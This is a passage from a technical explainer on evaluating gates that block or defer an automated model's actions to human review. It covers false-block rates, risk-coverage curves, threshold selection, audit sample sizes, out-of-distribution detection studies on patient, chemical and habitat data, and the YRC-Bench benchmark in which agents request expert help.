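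The false-block rate at a fixed catch rate is more concrete. The tester sets the threshold so that the gate catches, say, 95% of unfamiliar inputs, and reports how many familiar ones it blocks. Researchers call this FPR@95, for "false positive rate", but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues warn that the label has two meanings. Under the second, the tester sets the threshold to pass 95% of familiar inputs and reports the share of unfamiliar ones that also pass. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), on arc welding, uses the second definition, as do Li and colleagues, who found that confidence-based scores let through more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

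In operation, the waterworks can reproduce only the version that starts from familiar inputs, because it can collect data from ordinary days but not from next year's surprises. Either figure describes the actual gate only if the gate uses the threshold at which that figure was measured. Benchmarks often choose a new threshold for each set of unfamiliar images, but a working gate has to use one threshold for all of them.

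### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve shows how the rate of harm changes as a gate lets more actions run. The tester sorts past suggestions from least to most deviant and, at each point in the list, counts every suggestion up to that point as executed. The curve plots risk (the share of executed actions that do harm) against coverage (the share of all suggestions that are executed).

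*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives a general definition in which risk can be the average of any loss, so a drained reservoir can count for more than a slightly wasteful pump setting. Each threshold corresponds to one point on the curve, which describes the gate as it will run at that threshold.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under this curve as the main score for comparing methods. This score averages risk over every coverage level, including ones no operator would choose, and it depends heavily on the least deviant suggestions. If the least deviant one is harmful, the curve starts at 100% risk. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) therefore proposes measuring harm per suggestion instead, which reduces this effect.

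The curve also depends on the model. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) notes that a more accurate model can have a lower curve even if its errors are no easier to detect. To compare two gates fairly, the waterworks should test them on the same model's suggestions.

### A worked example

Suppose the waterworks tests a gate on 10,000 suggestions, 400 of which would be harmful. The gate blocks 1,500, including 250 of the harmful ones. The table compares this gate with having no gate and with blocking 1,500 suggestions at random.

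| | Actions run | Harmful actions run | Harm among executed actions | Harm per suggestion | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 10,000 | 400 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0 |
| Random blocking | 8,500 | 340 | 4.0% | 3.4% | 1,440 |
| Gate | 8,500 | 150 | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1,250 |

The gate's coverage is 85%. It catches 250 of 400 harmful actions, a catch rate of 62.5%, and blocks 1,250 of 9,600 harmless ones, a false-block rate of 13%. Five of every six blocks are false, which operators may find hard to tolerate even though the gate more than halves the harm rate.

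The most important comparison is with random blocking, because any gate that blocks actions reduces the number that do harm. Random blocking lowers harm per suggestion from 4.0% to 3.4%, but harm among executed actions stays at 4.0%. A fall in the rate among executed actions therefore shows that a gate blocks harmful actions more often than chance would.

How good a gate looks can depend on the costs of wrong actions and reviews. With the earlier figures of 100 for a wrong action and 2 for a review, and assuming that reviews prevent all the harm, having no gate costs 40,000. The gate costs 18,000, with 15,000 from harm and 3,000 from reviews. Reviewing every action would cost 20,000, so the gate saves only a tenth compared with having no automation.

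The results also have a margin of error. Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024), in *Monitizer*, a tool for testing such gates, use the standard approximation for a measured rate p from n cases:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 400 harmful cases, the catch rate lies between about 58% and 67%. If the same rate had been measured on only 40 cases, the range would be 47% to 78%.

### Setting a threshold without examples of the threat

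The test above is reassuring only if future harmful cases resemble the 400 in the sample. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, measured what happens when they don't. They took 24 combinations of image collection, network and detector, and exposed each to nine threats, including new kinds of object, blur and deliberate attacks. For every threat they chose the threshold in four ways, using

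- ordinary images only;
- ordinary images and examples of the coming threat;
- ordinary images and examples of the other eight threats;
- ordinary images and examples of all nine.

The detector was scored on whether it blocked wrong predictions and passed right ones. Thresholds set using examples of the threat it would later face performed best. This casts doubt on published results that rely on such examples, because a gate exists largely to handle unforeseen threats.

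More surprisingly, adding the other eight threats did not help. When the coming threat was unknown, ordinary images alone worked at least as well, provided the method for choosing the threshold suited them. Even when the examples included the coming threat, the other eight diluted it so much that its presence made no significant difference. In one case, the mixture contained both strange images that the model got right and near-normal images that it got wrong, which spread out the scores and moved the threshold away from its best value.

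The method that worked best with ordinary images alone was to maximise the geometric mean of the catch rate and the share of harmless cases that pass. For the gate in the table, this is √(0.625 × 0.87) = 0.74. A gate that blocks everything scores 0. Using the F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of blocks that are justified, led to thresholds that blocked every test image in 116 of 864 trials. Dang and colleagues attribute this to imbalanced data, because blocking everything gets a high F1 score when most of the examples are errors. Balancing the examples reduced the problem.

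For the waterworks, this suggests using past ordinary cases, including those where the model was wrong, and adding examples only of faults it has reason to expect. If pressure sensors of its type tend to stick, the data should include examples of stuck sensors but not a random assortment of other faults. The geometric mean gives the two error rates equal weight, so if a missed case costs far more than a review, the waterworks should choose the threshold based on those costs. The experiments used only image classifiers, so the finding about mixed threats may not apply to sensor data.

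### Tests before the gate goes live

**Replay** runs the model and the gate on past cases. As when setting a threshold, the cases must not have been used to develop either one, and similar cases must stay on the same side of the split. Dario and colleagues split their training and validation images by runway, since two pictures of one runway are nearly duplicates. The waterworks could split by date, fitting the gate on earlier months and replaying later ones, so that one hot afternoon does not appear on both sides.

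Replay measures how often the gate blocks, but harm is harder to measure because the records only show what happened after the operator's choice. If the model suggests a pump speed of 70% where the operator chose 60%, nobody knows what 70% would have done. Counting every disagreement as an error overstates the harm, since several settings may work. It is also risky to count agreement as success, because that assumes the operator was right.

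In **shadow running**, the model and gate receive live readings and the software records their decisions, but operators keep control and no suggested action runs. This reveals problems that don't appear in tidy historical data, such as late readings, changed units and a new sensor with a different range. It also shows how much work the gate would create for operators. At one suggestion a minute, four weeks produce about 40,000 decisions, enough to tell whether the gate would call an operator five times a day or fifty. The operators should not see the suggestions while they choose, or their choices will shift towards the model's.

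Shadow running doesn't capture the effects of the model's own actions, though. Pump settings affect later reservoir levels, so a model in control would gradually bring the plant into states that the operators' decisions never produce. A gate that blocks little in shadow mode may block much more in those states, or it may let the plant drift towards trouble while the readings stay within the training ranges.

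**Injected faults** test a gate on events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. An engineer alters ordinary cases by setting the pressure to 500 bar, freezing a sensor at 4 bar, or adding a slow drift. The engineer then checks whether the gate blocks the suggested action and whether that action would have done harm.

Which detector scores best can depend on which faults are tested. Azeem and colleagues tested 19 detectors on handwritten digits. GradNorm had the highest AUROC for random noise, 0.89, but an AUROC of 0 for inverted colours, meaning it scored every inverted image as more familiar than the ordinary ones. A version of the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.66 on noise, 1.00 on inverted colours and 0.49 on increased contrast. Averaging these three scores would hide the failure on contrast. The waterworks should therefore report scores for each fault separately, at several strengths.

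### Auditing the actions that run

Once the gate is live, an operator can audit a random sample of executed actions to estimate how many do harm. Auditing only actions that triggered an alarm would miss failures that didn't trigger one, and auditing only actions with high deviation scores would miss harmful actions on ordinary inputs.

If the true harm rate is r and the audited actions are independent, the chance of finding no harm in n audits is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest harm rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

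r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If auditors find no harm in 300 actions, the upper bound on the harm rate is therefore about 1%. If they find one harmful action, the bound rises to about 1.6%. Lowering the bound to about 0.1% takes about 3,000 audited actions with no harm. The margin-of-error formula from the worked example fails when auditors find no harm, because it gives a range of zero width.

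At one action a minute, auditing 2% means about 29 audits a day, so 300 audits take ten days and 3,000 take three and a half months. Actions minutes apart share the same conditions, so they provide less information than the formula assumes. Imperfect auditors also weaken the bound. If they recognise only 80% of harmful actions, 300 clean audits bound the true rate at about 1.2%.

More audits are needed if the same ones are also used to choose the threshold. Gogulapati applied an exact bound of this kind to 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, and divided the allowed 5% chance of a false certification among them. Certifying an error rate below 5% then takes at least 171 accepted images with no errors. With 250 labelled images, no threshold on the distance score could be certified at that limit. With 1,000, the best confidence score could be certified at a threshold that accepted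 85% of the test images, and 2% of those accepted were wrong.

### The missing outcomes of blocked actions

An operator can't determine the catch rate or the number of false blocks by auditing only executed actions, because both depend on what the blocked actions would have done. In the worked example, the waterworks would see the consequences of the 8,500 actions that ran. It would know that it had blocked 1,500 others, but not that 250 of those would have been harmful.

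Image classification largely avoids this problem. Reading a scan does not change it, so a specialist who reads a blocked scan can usually determine the correct answer and check whether the model was right. When an operator replaces a suggested pump setting, only the operator's setting takes effect, so no one observes what the suggested one would have done.

Evaluators can recover some of the missing information. If the operator independently picks the same setting as the model and it works, the block was false. A simulator can estimate the effect of other settings, but it may be least accurate in the unusual conditions that trigger blocks. Experts can judge the suggestion afterwards, preferably without knowing that the gate blocked it.

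The only way to measure the false-block rate directly is to release a random share of blocked actions. If the waterworks released 75 of the 1,500, it would expect 12 or 13 to do harm, and would learn only that the harmful share of blocked actions is probably between 8% and 25%. Releasing blocked actions may be acceptable for 1% pump adjustments, which an operator can reverse in minutes. It is not acceptable for actions like cutting off a district's water, so their false-block rate has to remain an estimate.

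## Experiments on tabular data: patient records, chemicals and habitats

Most tests of gates use images, but the waterworks' 20 readings are more like hospital records, chemical descriptors and climate data, which are all tables of measurements. As with images, most studies of such tables test whether a score separates unfamiliar cases from familiar ones, and few check whether the model's predictions are worse for cases with high scores.

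### One corrupted value

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) ran an experiment that resembles case A, the broken pressure sensor. They trained models to predict whether an intensive-care patient would die in hospital, using the first 48 hours of data. Their two datasets were MIMIC-III, with 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital, and eICU, with 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States. Each patient had 588 features: six statistics, such as the minimum and the mean, for each of 14 measurements over seven time windows.

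They then multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, and repeated this for 100 different features. They used AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, to measure how well each model's uncertainty separated altered patients from unaltered ones. For most models the AUROC fell well below 0.5 as the factor grew, because these models became more certain as the values became more extreme.

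Single networks, logistic regression and ordinary ensembles of networks behaved this way. Two kinds of predictive model did better. One was an ensemble whose training pulls each member towards a different random starting point, which keeps the members diverse. The other was a network with random weights, but it predicted deaths poorly (an AUROC of about 0.62, against 0.82 to 0.85 for the other models), and Ulmer and colleagues suspect that its better result came from underfitting.

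Two scores that don't depend on the prediction task also did well. One uses an autoencoder, which compresses each patient's record into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar patient. The other uses probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA), a similar method based on linear relationships.

Two of the three researchers had already run a smaller version of the test in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data* (Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti, 2020). An autoencoder was better than ensembles at flagging unfamiliar patients, but the ensembles' uncertainty was the best guide to which predictions would be wrong on ordinary test patients. A gate that used only one of these scores would therefore be worse at one of the two tasks.

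### Why confidence grows far from the data

The mechanism is easiest to see in logistic regression. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get the log-odds of death, and converts that sum into a probability. Suppose a patient has log-odds of −2, a 12% risk, and one feature adds 0.45 to that total (a standardised value of 1.5 times a weight of 0.3).

If a fault multiplies the feature by 10, its contribution rises to 4.5 and the log-odds to 2.05, which is an 89% risk of death. Without the fault, the model predicted an 88% chance of survival, so the confidence score used by a gate would barely change. If the fault multiplies the feature by 100, the log-odds exceed 42 and the predicted risk is practically 100%.

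A ReLU network behaves the same way once an input is far enough from the training data, because there it follows a single linear piece. Averaging several networks helps only where they disagree. According to Ulmer and colleagues, each network divides the input space into regions that can extend outwards without limit. Networks trained on the same data have slightly different boundaries, and they disagree in the narrow wedges between them. An input with a corrupted value usually lands outside these wedges, where every network gives the same answer with near certainty.

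### What a range check would do

Ulmer and colleagues did not include a range check, but its performance is easy to estimate. With about 14,800 training patients in MIMIC-III, each feature's training range would run from about −4 to 4 if the features are standardised and normally distributed. Multiplying a value by 10 would then put it outside the range if it was originally more than 0.4 from the average, which is true of 69% of values. The table gives the share of patients that three rules would block, assuming that all 588 features are independent.

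| Factor | Count rule, k = 0 | Count rule, k = 2 | Magnitude rule, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unaltered) | 7.6% | under 0.01% | practically 0% |
| 10 | 71% | 0.2% | 42% |
| 100 | 97% | 0.3% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.4% |

The magnitude rule catches nearly every patient at the larger factors with no false blocks. The strict count rule catches more at a factor of 10, but sends up to one in 13 ordinary patients to review. The count rule with k = 2 is useless here because the experiment changes only one feature per patient. Altered values that stay in range were close to the average before the change, and the model has seen similar values in training.

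A real fault would probably affect more features. If a monitor reported every heart rate ten times too high for 48 hours, the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation would all be wrong in each of the seven windows. With 28 wrong features, a count rule with k = 2 would have a good chance of blocking. The experiment is therefore a harder test for count rules than most equipment faults would be.

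Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, repeated the multiplication test with newer data and many more scores. They used 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. They compared seven models of the data itself with 17 scores that use the output or internal values of a trained predictor, and they tried the latter on three network designs. These are some of their AUROC values for eICU:

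| Score | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of a simple network | 0.405 | 0.271 | 0.142 |
| Confidence of a transformer | 0.509 | 0.558 | 0.713 |
| Mahalanobis distance on a residual network's internal values | 0.744 | 0.889 | 0.913 |
| Local outlier factor on the patient's features | 0.844 | 0.894 | 0.905 |

An AUROC of 0.142 means that the network assigned higher confidence to the corrupted patient record than to the ordinary one in 86% of pairs. A gate that sent the least confident predictions to review would therefore be more likely to execute actions automatically for corrupted records than for ordinary ones.

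The transformer, which weighs features against each other, avoided this reversal, but in a two-dimensional example its confidence still grew in some directions away from the data. The local outlier factor compares the density of the data around a new case with the density around its neighbours. It did best at a factor of 10, when the corruption is hardest to detect.

Under the same assumptions as in the previous table, a range check with k = 0 would have an AUROC of about 0.82 at a factor of 10 and 0.96 at 1,000. The true figures would probably be lower, because real features don't fit these assumptions as neatly and multiplying a value of zero leaves it unchanged. Still, the estimate suggests that a plain range check would be competitive with sophisticated scores on this kind of fault, and far better than the predictor's confidence.

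### Groups of unfamiliar patients

Corrupted values are easier to detect than unfamiliar groups of patients. Ulmer and colleagues also removed whole groups from the training data, such as one sex, one ethnic group, emergency admissions or people with epilepsy, and tested whether the scores would flag them later. The scores clearly flagged only newborns. All the models, including the autoencoder and PPCA, failed on the other groups.

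A group can differ clearly from the rest even when each of its members looks ordinary. Suppose 1,000 excluded patients have an average blood pressure 0.1 standard deviations above that of 14,000 training patients. A statistical test would easily detect the difference, but a gate that checks one patient's blood pressure at a time would have an AUROC of only 0.53, because the two distributions overlap almost completely. Detecting such a shift requires comparing many recent patients with the training data, which should be done in routine monitoring rather than by a gate on individual actions.

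Two of the results show that unfamiliarity can be a poor guide to error. Emergency admissions were almost indistinguishable from familiar patients, yet the models predicted their deaths markedly worse, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74. In contrast, MIMIC-III and eICU patients barely overlap when plotted together, and the autoencoder and PPCA separated them better than the other scores did, but models trained on either dataset predicted deaths well in the other. A gate based on those scores would have missed many bad predictions for emergency admissions and blocked many good ones for patients from the other dataset.

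*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) reports more encouraging results. The data covered 15,753 patients in an Amsterdam intensive-care unit, with one row per day of stay. The intended model would predict whether a patient who leaves the unit will die or return within seven days, so it should be used only when doctors are considering discharge. Zadorozhny and colleagues selected 56 features and compared six scores, none of which depends on the predictor.

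When trained on patients' last day in the unit, five of the six scores rated earlier days as more unfamiliar the further they were from discharge. The best score was a normalizing flow, a model that reshapes the data into a normal distribution to estimate how likely each case is. It almost perfectly distinguished patients on their last day from those four or five days before discharge. It also detected patients on ventilators better than the other scores, although no feature recorded ventilation, and it reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98 for patients on drugs that support the heart and blood pressure.

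For 130 COVID-19 patients, the flow scored above 0.90, while the autoencoders and PPCA scored above 0.70. The flow did equally well on 140 patients who were only suspected of having COVID-19, so its high score may not reflect the detection of a new disease. Both groups came from a separate COVID-19 data collection, and the flow may partly have recognised differences in how staff recorded the data, or very ill patients. Zadorozhny and colleagues also warn that a score can flag a rare but important outcome as an unfamiliar case. Only 4.9% of their patients died or returned, and if those patients have unusual readings, a gate will send many of them to review even though the model learned from others like them.

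The flow did not succeed consistently on data from other hospitals. In the benchmark by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, it separated eICU patients from MIMIC-IV patients perfectly when trained on eICU. But when it was trained on MIMIC-IV patients first admitted to the cardiovascular unit and tested on patients from other units, its AUROC was 0.318, far worse than guessing. An autoencoder scored 0.794 on the same task. A hospital or a waterworks would therefore have to compare scoring methods on its own data.

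Age was the hardest split in the benchmark. When patients over 70 were the familiar group and younger patients the unfamiliar one, every score had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.52 on eICU. A range check on age alone would have caught every younger patient, because the training range would start at 70. A check on sex would be just as simple if the training data contained only women. When a designer knows which groups are missing from the training data, an explicit rule on the relevant feature is more reliable than a score that mixes that feature with hundreds of others. Whether the rule should block the action depends on how well the model predicts for the missing group.

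### Realistic values in unfamiliar combinations

Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, ran an experiment that resembles case C, the burst main. They again used MIMIC-III to predict deaths, but altered the records of two groups of patients. In the first group, they replaced some of each patient's entries with random numbers. In the second, they replaced them with entries from other patients, so every value was realistic but the combination might not be. A range check would detect almost nothing in the second group.

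The researchers compared an ensemble of eight transformers with SNGP, which modifies a network so that its uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The two methods predicted deaths equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.86. They set each threshold so that 30% of ordinary test patients exceeded it.

| Alteration | Missed by the ensemble | Missed by SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 1.6% | 0.6% |
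| Entries from other patients | 33.7% | 22.3% |

SNGP was better on both, but the gate blocked 30% of ordinary patients. Blocking 30% of patients at random would miss 70% of altered ones. Few hospitals or waterworks could review almost a third of ordinary cases, and a stricter limit on false blocks would make the gate miss more altered cases.

Some of the misses are harmless, because intensive-care records consist largely of repeated heart rates, blood pressures and oxygen levels, and swapping one normal heart rate for another hardly changes the record. Other swaps may produce combinations that no living patient could have, so the experiment doesn't establish how often either method would miss a real patient with an unusual condition. The ensemble's failures on random numbers are more worrying, because it missed some records in which more than half of the entries were random.

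*Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* (Alom, Tran and colleagues, October 2026) examines an error closer to those in clinical practice. Classifiers that identify tumours from chemical marks on their DNA sometimes assign an unknown tumour type to a known one with high confidence. The researchers trained a network on 65 classes of sarcoma, a cancer of bone and soft tissue, and tested whether five scores separated brain tumours from sarcomas. All five scores used 500 of the network's internal values.

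| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Angle to the main direction of each known class | 0.975 |
| Distance to the five nearest training samples | 0.974 |
| Error in rebuilding the values by regression | 0.931 |
| Squared distance from the training average | 0.905 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.607 |

The Mahalanobis distance probably did poorly because the researchers had too few samples to estimate its covariance matrix well. With 500 values, the matrix has 125,250 distinct entries, and there were 832 training samples. The plain squared distance, which doesn't use a covariance matrix, did much better.

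Alom and colleagues also collected 33 clinical samples that a classifier in clinical use had got wrong, all from tumour types outside the training data. The angle-based score separated these from familiar samples with an AUROC of 0.976, and at the best threshold its two error rates averaged 3.2%. These are real mistakes by a working system, which makes them better evidence than artificially corrupted data. However, because all 33 were deliberately unfamiliar, the test doesn't measure how many of the classifier's errors on familiar tumour types the score would miss.

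### Chemicals outside the domain

Sahigara and colleagues compared domain rules with the prediction errors of two neural networks that predict how strongly a chemical builds up in fish relative to the surrounding water. Each network used five descriptors and learned from 378 compounds. One test set had 95 compounds drawn at random from the same collection. The other had 108 compounds from a separate source, EPI Suite, and was less like the training data.

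For each rule, Sahigara and colleagues counted the excluded compounds and compared their prediction errors with those of the admitted ones. The next table covers the first network, Model 2. The errors are root mean squares calculated from the paper's accuracy figures. They are on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so an error of 0.6 means a typical prediction is wrong by a factor of four. Without a rule, the error is 0.60 on the random test set and 0.83 on EPI Suite.

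| Rule | Random set: excluded of 95 | Error, admitted / excluded | EPI Suite: excluded of 108 | Error, admitted / excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range box | 0 | 0.60 / none | 2 | 0.76 / 2.55 |
| Rotated range box | 2 | 0.59 / 0.96 | 3 | 0.74 / 2.28 |
| Convex hull | 22 | 0.61 / 0.56 | 31 | 0.70 / 1.07 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the centre | 6 | 0.61 / 0.43 | 5 | 0.82 / 0.98 |
| Five nearest neighbours, looser limit | 8 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 13 | 0.67 / 1.53 |
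| Five nearest neighbours, stricter limit | 14 | 0.61 / 0.50 | 31 | 0.64 / 1.16 |
| Estimated data density | 29 | 0.55 / 0.70 | 46 | 0.64 / 1.02 |

(For the looser nearest-neighbour limit, the paper also prints differences of 0.859 and 1.342 between excluded and admitted compounds. These contradict its accuracy figures, which imply about 0 and 0.86.)

The range box is a count rule with k = 0. In the random set, two or three compounds would be expected to fall outside it by chance, but none did. In the EPI Suite set, it excluded only two compounds, but the model's predictions for them were off by a factor of about 350, and those two accounted for 18% of the total squared error. A range check can therefore exclude very few cases and still prevent some of the worst errors.

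Distance to the nearest neighbours gave better results than the convex hull. The fairest comparison is on EPI Suite, where the hull and the stricter neighbour limit each excluded 31 compounds. The error on the remaining compounds was 0.70 with the hull and 0.64 with the neighbour limit. The looser neighbour limit also gave a lower error than the hull, while admitting 18 more compounds. Image experiments also found that distance from training cases predicts errors better than hull membership.

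On the random test set, most rules did not help. The model predicted the compounds excluded by the hull, the Mahalanobis distance and the stricter neighbour limit slightly better than the admitted ones, but these differences are too small to suggest that unfamiliar compounds are easier to predict. The hull excluded 22 compounds, and its difference of 0.05 is about half its standard error. More plausibly, when new cases come from the same source as the training cases, the few that fall outside a boundary are mostly ordinary, and excluding them only reduces coverage.

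The gains on EPI Suite also depend on only a few compounds. Sahigara and colleagues point out three that several rules excluded and whose build-up the model badly underestimated. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a regulator because they make a chemical look safer than it is. But without those three compounds, the rules would look much less useful. Five of the rules also excluded a compound in the same test set that the model predicted well.

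The results for the second network, Model 5, are another reason to avoid general conclusions. The range box excluded no compounds from the random set and one from EPI Suite, whose error was hardly larger than the rest. The hull excluded 16 and 21 compounds respectively, with errors only about 0.05 higher than those of the admitted compounds. The Mahalanobis distance excluded only five and six, and their errors were about 0.3 lower than those of the admitted compounds on both test sets. Estimated density reduced the error on EPI Suite from 0.81 to 0.58, but it excluded 47 of the 108 compounds.

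The threshold mattered as much as the choice of distance. For the neighbour distance, the looser limit in the table is the distance that 5% of training compounds exceed, and the stricter one is the training average plus half a standard deviation. A limit of three times the training average would have excluded only one EPI Suite compound. Sahigara and colleagues chose the 5% limit partly because of its results on these test sets, so it may perform somewhat worse on new chemicals. They recommend trying all available rules before judging a new set of compounds.

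### Habitat maps that report both measures

Ecologists use records of where a species lives to predict where else it could live, or where it will live after the climate changes. These predictions often involve conditions outside the range of the training data, so ecologists have developed tools to map where this happens.

The best known is the multivariate environmental similarity surface (MESS), which Elith and colleagues introduced in 2010. If any variable is out of range at a location, MESS equals −100 times the largest excess. If all are in range, MESS is positive and falls towards 0 as any variable approaches the edge of its training range. In the waterworks example, MESS would be about −12,350 for the broken sensor, −8 for the heatwave and roughly 1 for the burst main, the same as for a summer day with equally high outflow. Users who mark every negative value as unreliable turn this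 magnitude score back into a count rule with k = 0.

*Constraints on interpretation of ecological niche models by limited environmental ranges* (Owens and colleagues, 2013) introduced mobility-oriented parity (MOP) as an extension of MESS. The paper examined several modelling methods using an invented species, whose true habitat was therefore known, and two earlier studies of real species. Every method made biologically unrealistic predictions when it extrapolated beyond the training conditions.

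MOP measures the average distance from a location to the closest part of the training data, by default the closest 1%. For the waterworks' 1,000 cases, this would be the ten nearest. The software also counts out-of-range variables. Users have to switch the distance calculation on, and the manual, R Documentation's *Analysis of extrapolation risks using the MOP metric*, says they can run it inside the training ranges (the default), outside them, or everywhere.

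With the default setting, the count describes locations where at least one variable is out of range, and the distance describes the rest. A gate could use them in the same way, first blocking inputs with too many features out of range and then checking the distance of inputs with none. The burst main would pass the first check, but the second could block it. With k = 2, however, the broken sensor's single out-of-range reading would not trigger the count, and the default would leave its distance uncalculated. A gate should therefore calculate the distance for every input.

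Cobos (2024), in *Detailed multivariate comparisons of environments with mobility oriented parity*, reports that the distance is a good indicator of how reliably one can interpret predictions in unfamiliar conditions. Cobos also examines how the distance changes with the number, density and position of the training points, and suggests using the list of out-of-range variables to decide which to leave out of a model. At the waterworks, if water temperature keeps leaving its range and adds little to the predictions, removing it from the model may be better than calling an operator every hot day.

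In *Dispersal and extrapolation on the accuracy of temporal predictions from distribution models* (2017), Uribe-Rivera, Soto-Azat and colleagues tested a habitat model against real outcomes for Darwin's frog, a small, endangered species of Chile and Argentina. They trained the model on 28 locations where people had found the frog between 1950 and 1975, using five climate variables. They then predicted where it would live about 40 years later and checked the predictions against surveys from 2000 to 2014, which found it at 83 locations and not at 54 others.

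In 39% of the study area, at least one climate variable had moved outside its earlier range. The researchers found no new combinations of in-range values, so the study tested only range checks. Predictions were significantly less accurate in the out-of-range areas. The model missed more of the places where the frog lived, but was not significantly worse at recognising places without it.

This weakly supports a count rule with k = 0. The significance tests compared 15 versions of the model, all checked against the same 137 locations, so the small p-values don't guarantee the same result at other locations or for other species. The out-of-range areas may also differ in other ways, such as forest loss, which the model ignored. Uribe-Rivera and colleagues cite an earlier test by Dobrowski and colleagues in which accuracy was about the same on average in familiar and unfamiliar climates, but varied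 more in unfamiliar ones. Greater variation alone could justify review for high-stakes actions, because it makes a very bad prediction more likely.

None of these patient, chemical or habitat studies compares how a magnitude rule and a count rule that tolerates some out-of-range features affect prediction errors. Sahigara and colleagues come closest, but their only count rule tolerates no out-of-range features (k = 0) and excludes almost nothing. A proper comparison would need a lot of data. If 39% of the 137 locations in the frog survey were out of range, dividing those roughly 53 locations by count, from one to five, and then by distance would leave only a handful in most groups.

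## Experiments with agents and robots that hand over control

An agent acts many times within one task, and each action changes the situation it faces next. At every step, the gate therefore either runs the agent's action or has an expert act instead.

### A benchmark for asking an expert

Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *YRC-Bench*, a set of simulated tasks for comparing such gates. YRC stands for "yield and request control". Benjamin Plaut, who led the work on the guarantee for agents that ask a mentor, is a co-author, but this work is experimental.

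The preprint reports results for 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five tasks for a robot arm. The agent, called the novice, learned on easier tasks and then faced harder or altered ones, such as mazes of another size or blocks in other colours. In the mazes and games, the expert was a second program trained on the new tasks, and for the robot arm it was a hand-written program. The score combines the task reward with a fixed penalty for each use of the expert, so a gate can score poorly by calling the expert too often or too rarely.

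The designer of a gate could not use the expert or the new tasks in advance, just as a waterworks cannot rehearse next year's emergencies. To choose a threshold anyway, Danesh and colleagues simulated the shift:

1. Train a weaker copy of the novice, for example for half as long.
2. Go back to the original tasks, with the weak copy as the novice and the real novice as the expert.
3. Run the weak copy 64 times and record the gate's score at each step.
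4. Try the lowest score, the highest and every tenth percentile in between as thresholds, and keep the one that earns the most.

The waterworks could train a weak copy of its model on half of its 1,000 cases and let the full model stand in for the operator. But the weak copy's mistakes come from too little training, and mistakes during a burst main may look quite different. The benchmark also favours this method, because Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they could not build a weak copy that did about as well on the old tasks as the novice did on the new ones. A designer cannot check for that match without results from the new tasks, which they do not have.

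### Which gates did well

Counting every variant, the experiment covered 23 methods.

| Type of gate | Variants | When the expert acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 3 | never, always, or on a coin toss at each step |
| Random requests | 1 | at random, at a rate chosen in the simulated shift |
| Confidence | 5 | when the novice's output shows low confidence |
| Deep SVDD | 7 | when the situation is unfamiliar |
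| Reinforcement learning | 7 | when a gate trained on the new tasks, with the expert, decides so |

Deep SVDD (support vector data description) trains a network to place familiar inputs close to a fixed centre. A new input's deviation score is its distance from that centre, so this is a magnitude rule with a learned distance. The last group had access that no real designer would have, and its results indicate how well a gate could do.

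No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, partly because close variants of the same method compete for first place. Even together, the methods tuned in the simulated shift came first in only 14 environments, so the fixed rules apparently came first in the other five.

Requesting help at random beat more elaborate methods in several environments. A likely reason is that the expert is better than the novice at almost every step, so the amount of help matters more than its timing. For example, a novice stuck in the corner of a maze gets out whenever help comes. Random requests would not work for irreversible actions, because a gate that hands over control on a random 30% of steps lets 70% of disastrous actions run.

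The confidence scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, with the clearest gaps in the games and the robot tasks. This is weaker evidence against OOD detection than it seems, because ten is barely more than half and Danesh and colleagues ran Deep SVDD with default settings. The preprint also gives conflicting descriptions of the gate. In the main text, the novice yields control in unfamiliar situations, but in the appendix it yields when the anomaly score is below the threshold, which would normally mean a familiar situation. This may be an error only in the write-up, but if the software worked that way too, the comparison provides no evidence about OOD detection.

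Danesh and colleagues then replaced one part of the best gate at a time to find what limited its performance. Choosing its threshold on the real new tasks instead of simulated ones made little difference in most environments. Replacing the candidate rules with gates trained on the new tasks brought large gains in 10 of the 19 environments. So the thresholds were mostly about right, but a threshold on a single score was too simple a rule.

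### Looking unfamiliar and needing help

Blocks in a new colour look unfamiliar, but the arm has to make the same movements as before. In a larger maze, each view may look familiar, but the route is longer than any the novice has learned. A gate based on appearance would call the expert for the blocks but not for the maze, so flagging novelty does not necessarily prevent errors. Danesh and colleagues similarly conclude that simple confidence scores often suffice when a shift mainly affects the agent's behaviour rather than the look of its surroundings.

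The novice's internal values are not a reliable guide to when it should hand over control either. In 15 of the 19 environments, the trained gates did better when they received the raw observations than when they had only the novice's internal values or outputs. A network trained only to perform a task may not learn to detect situations it can't handle.

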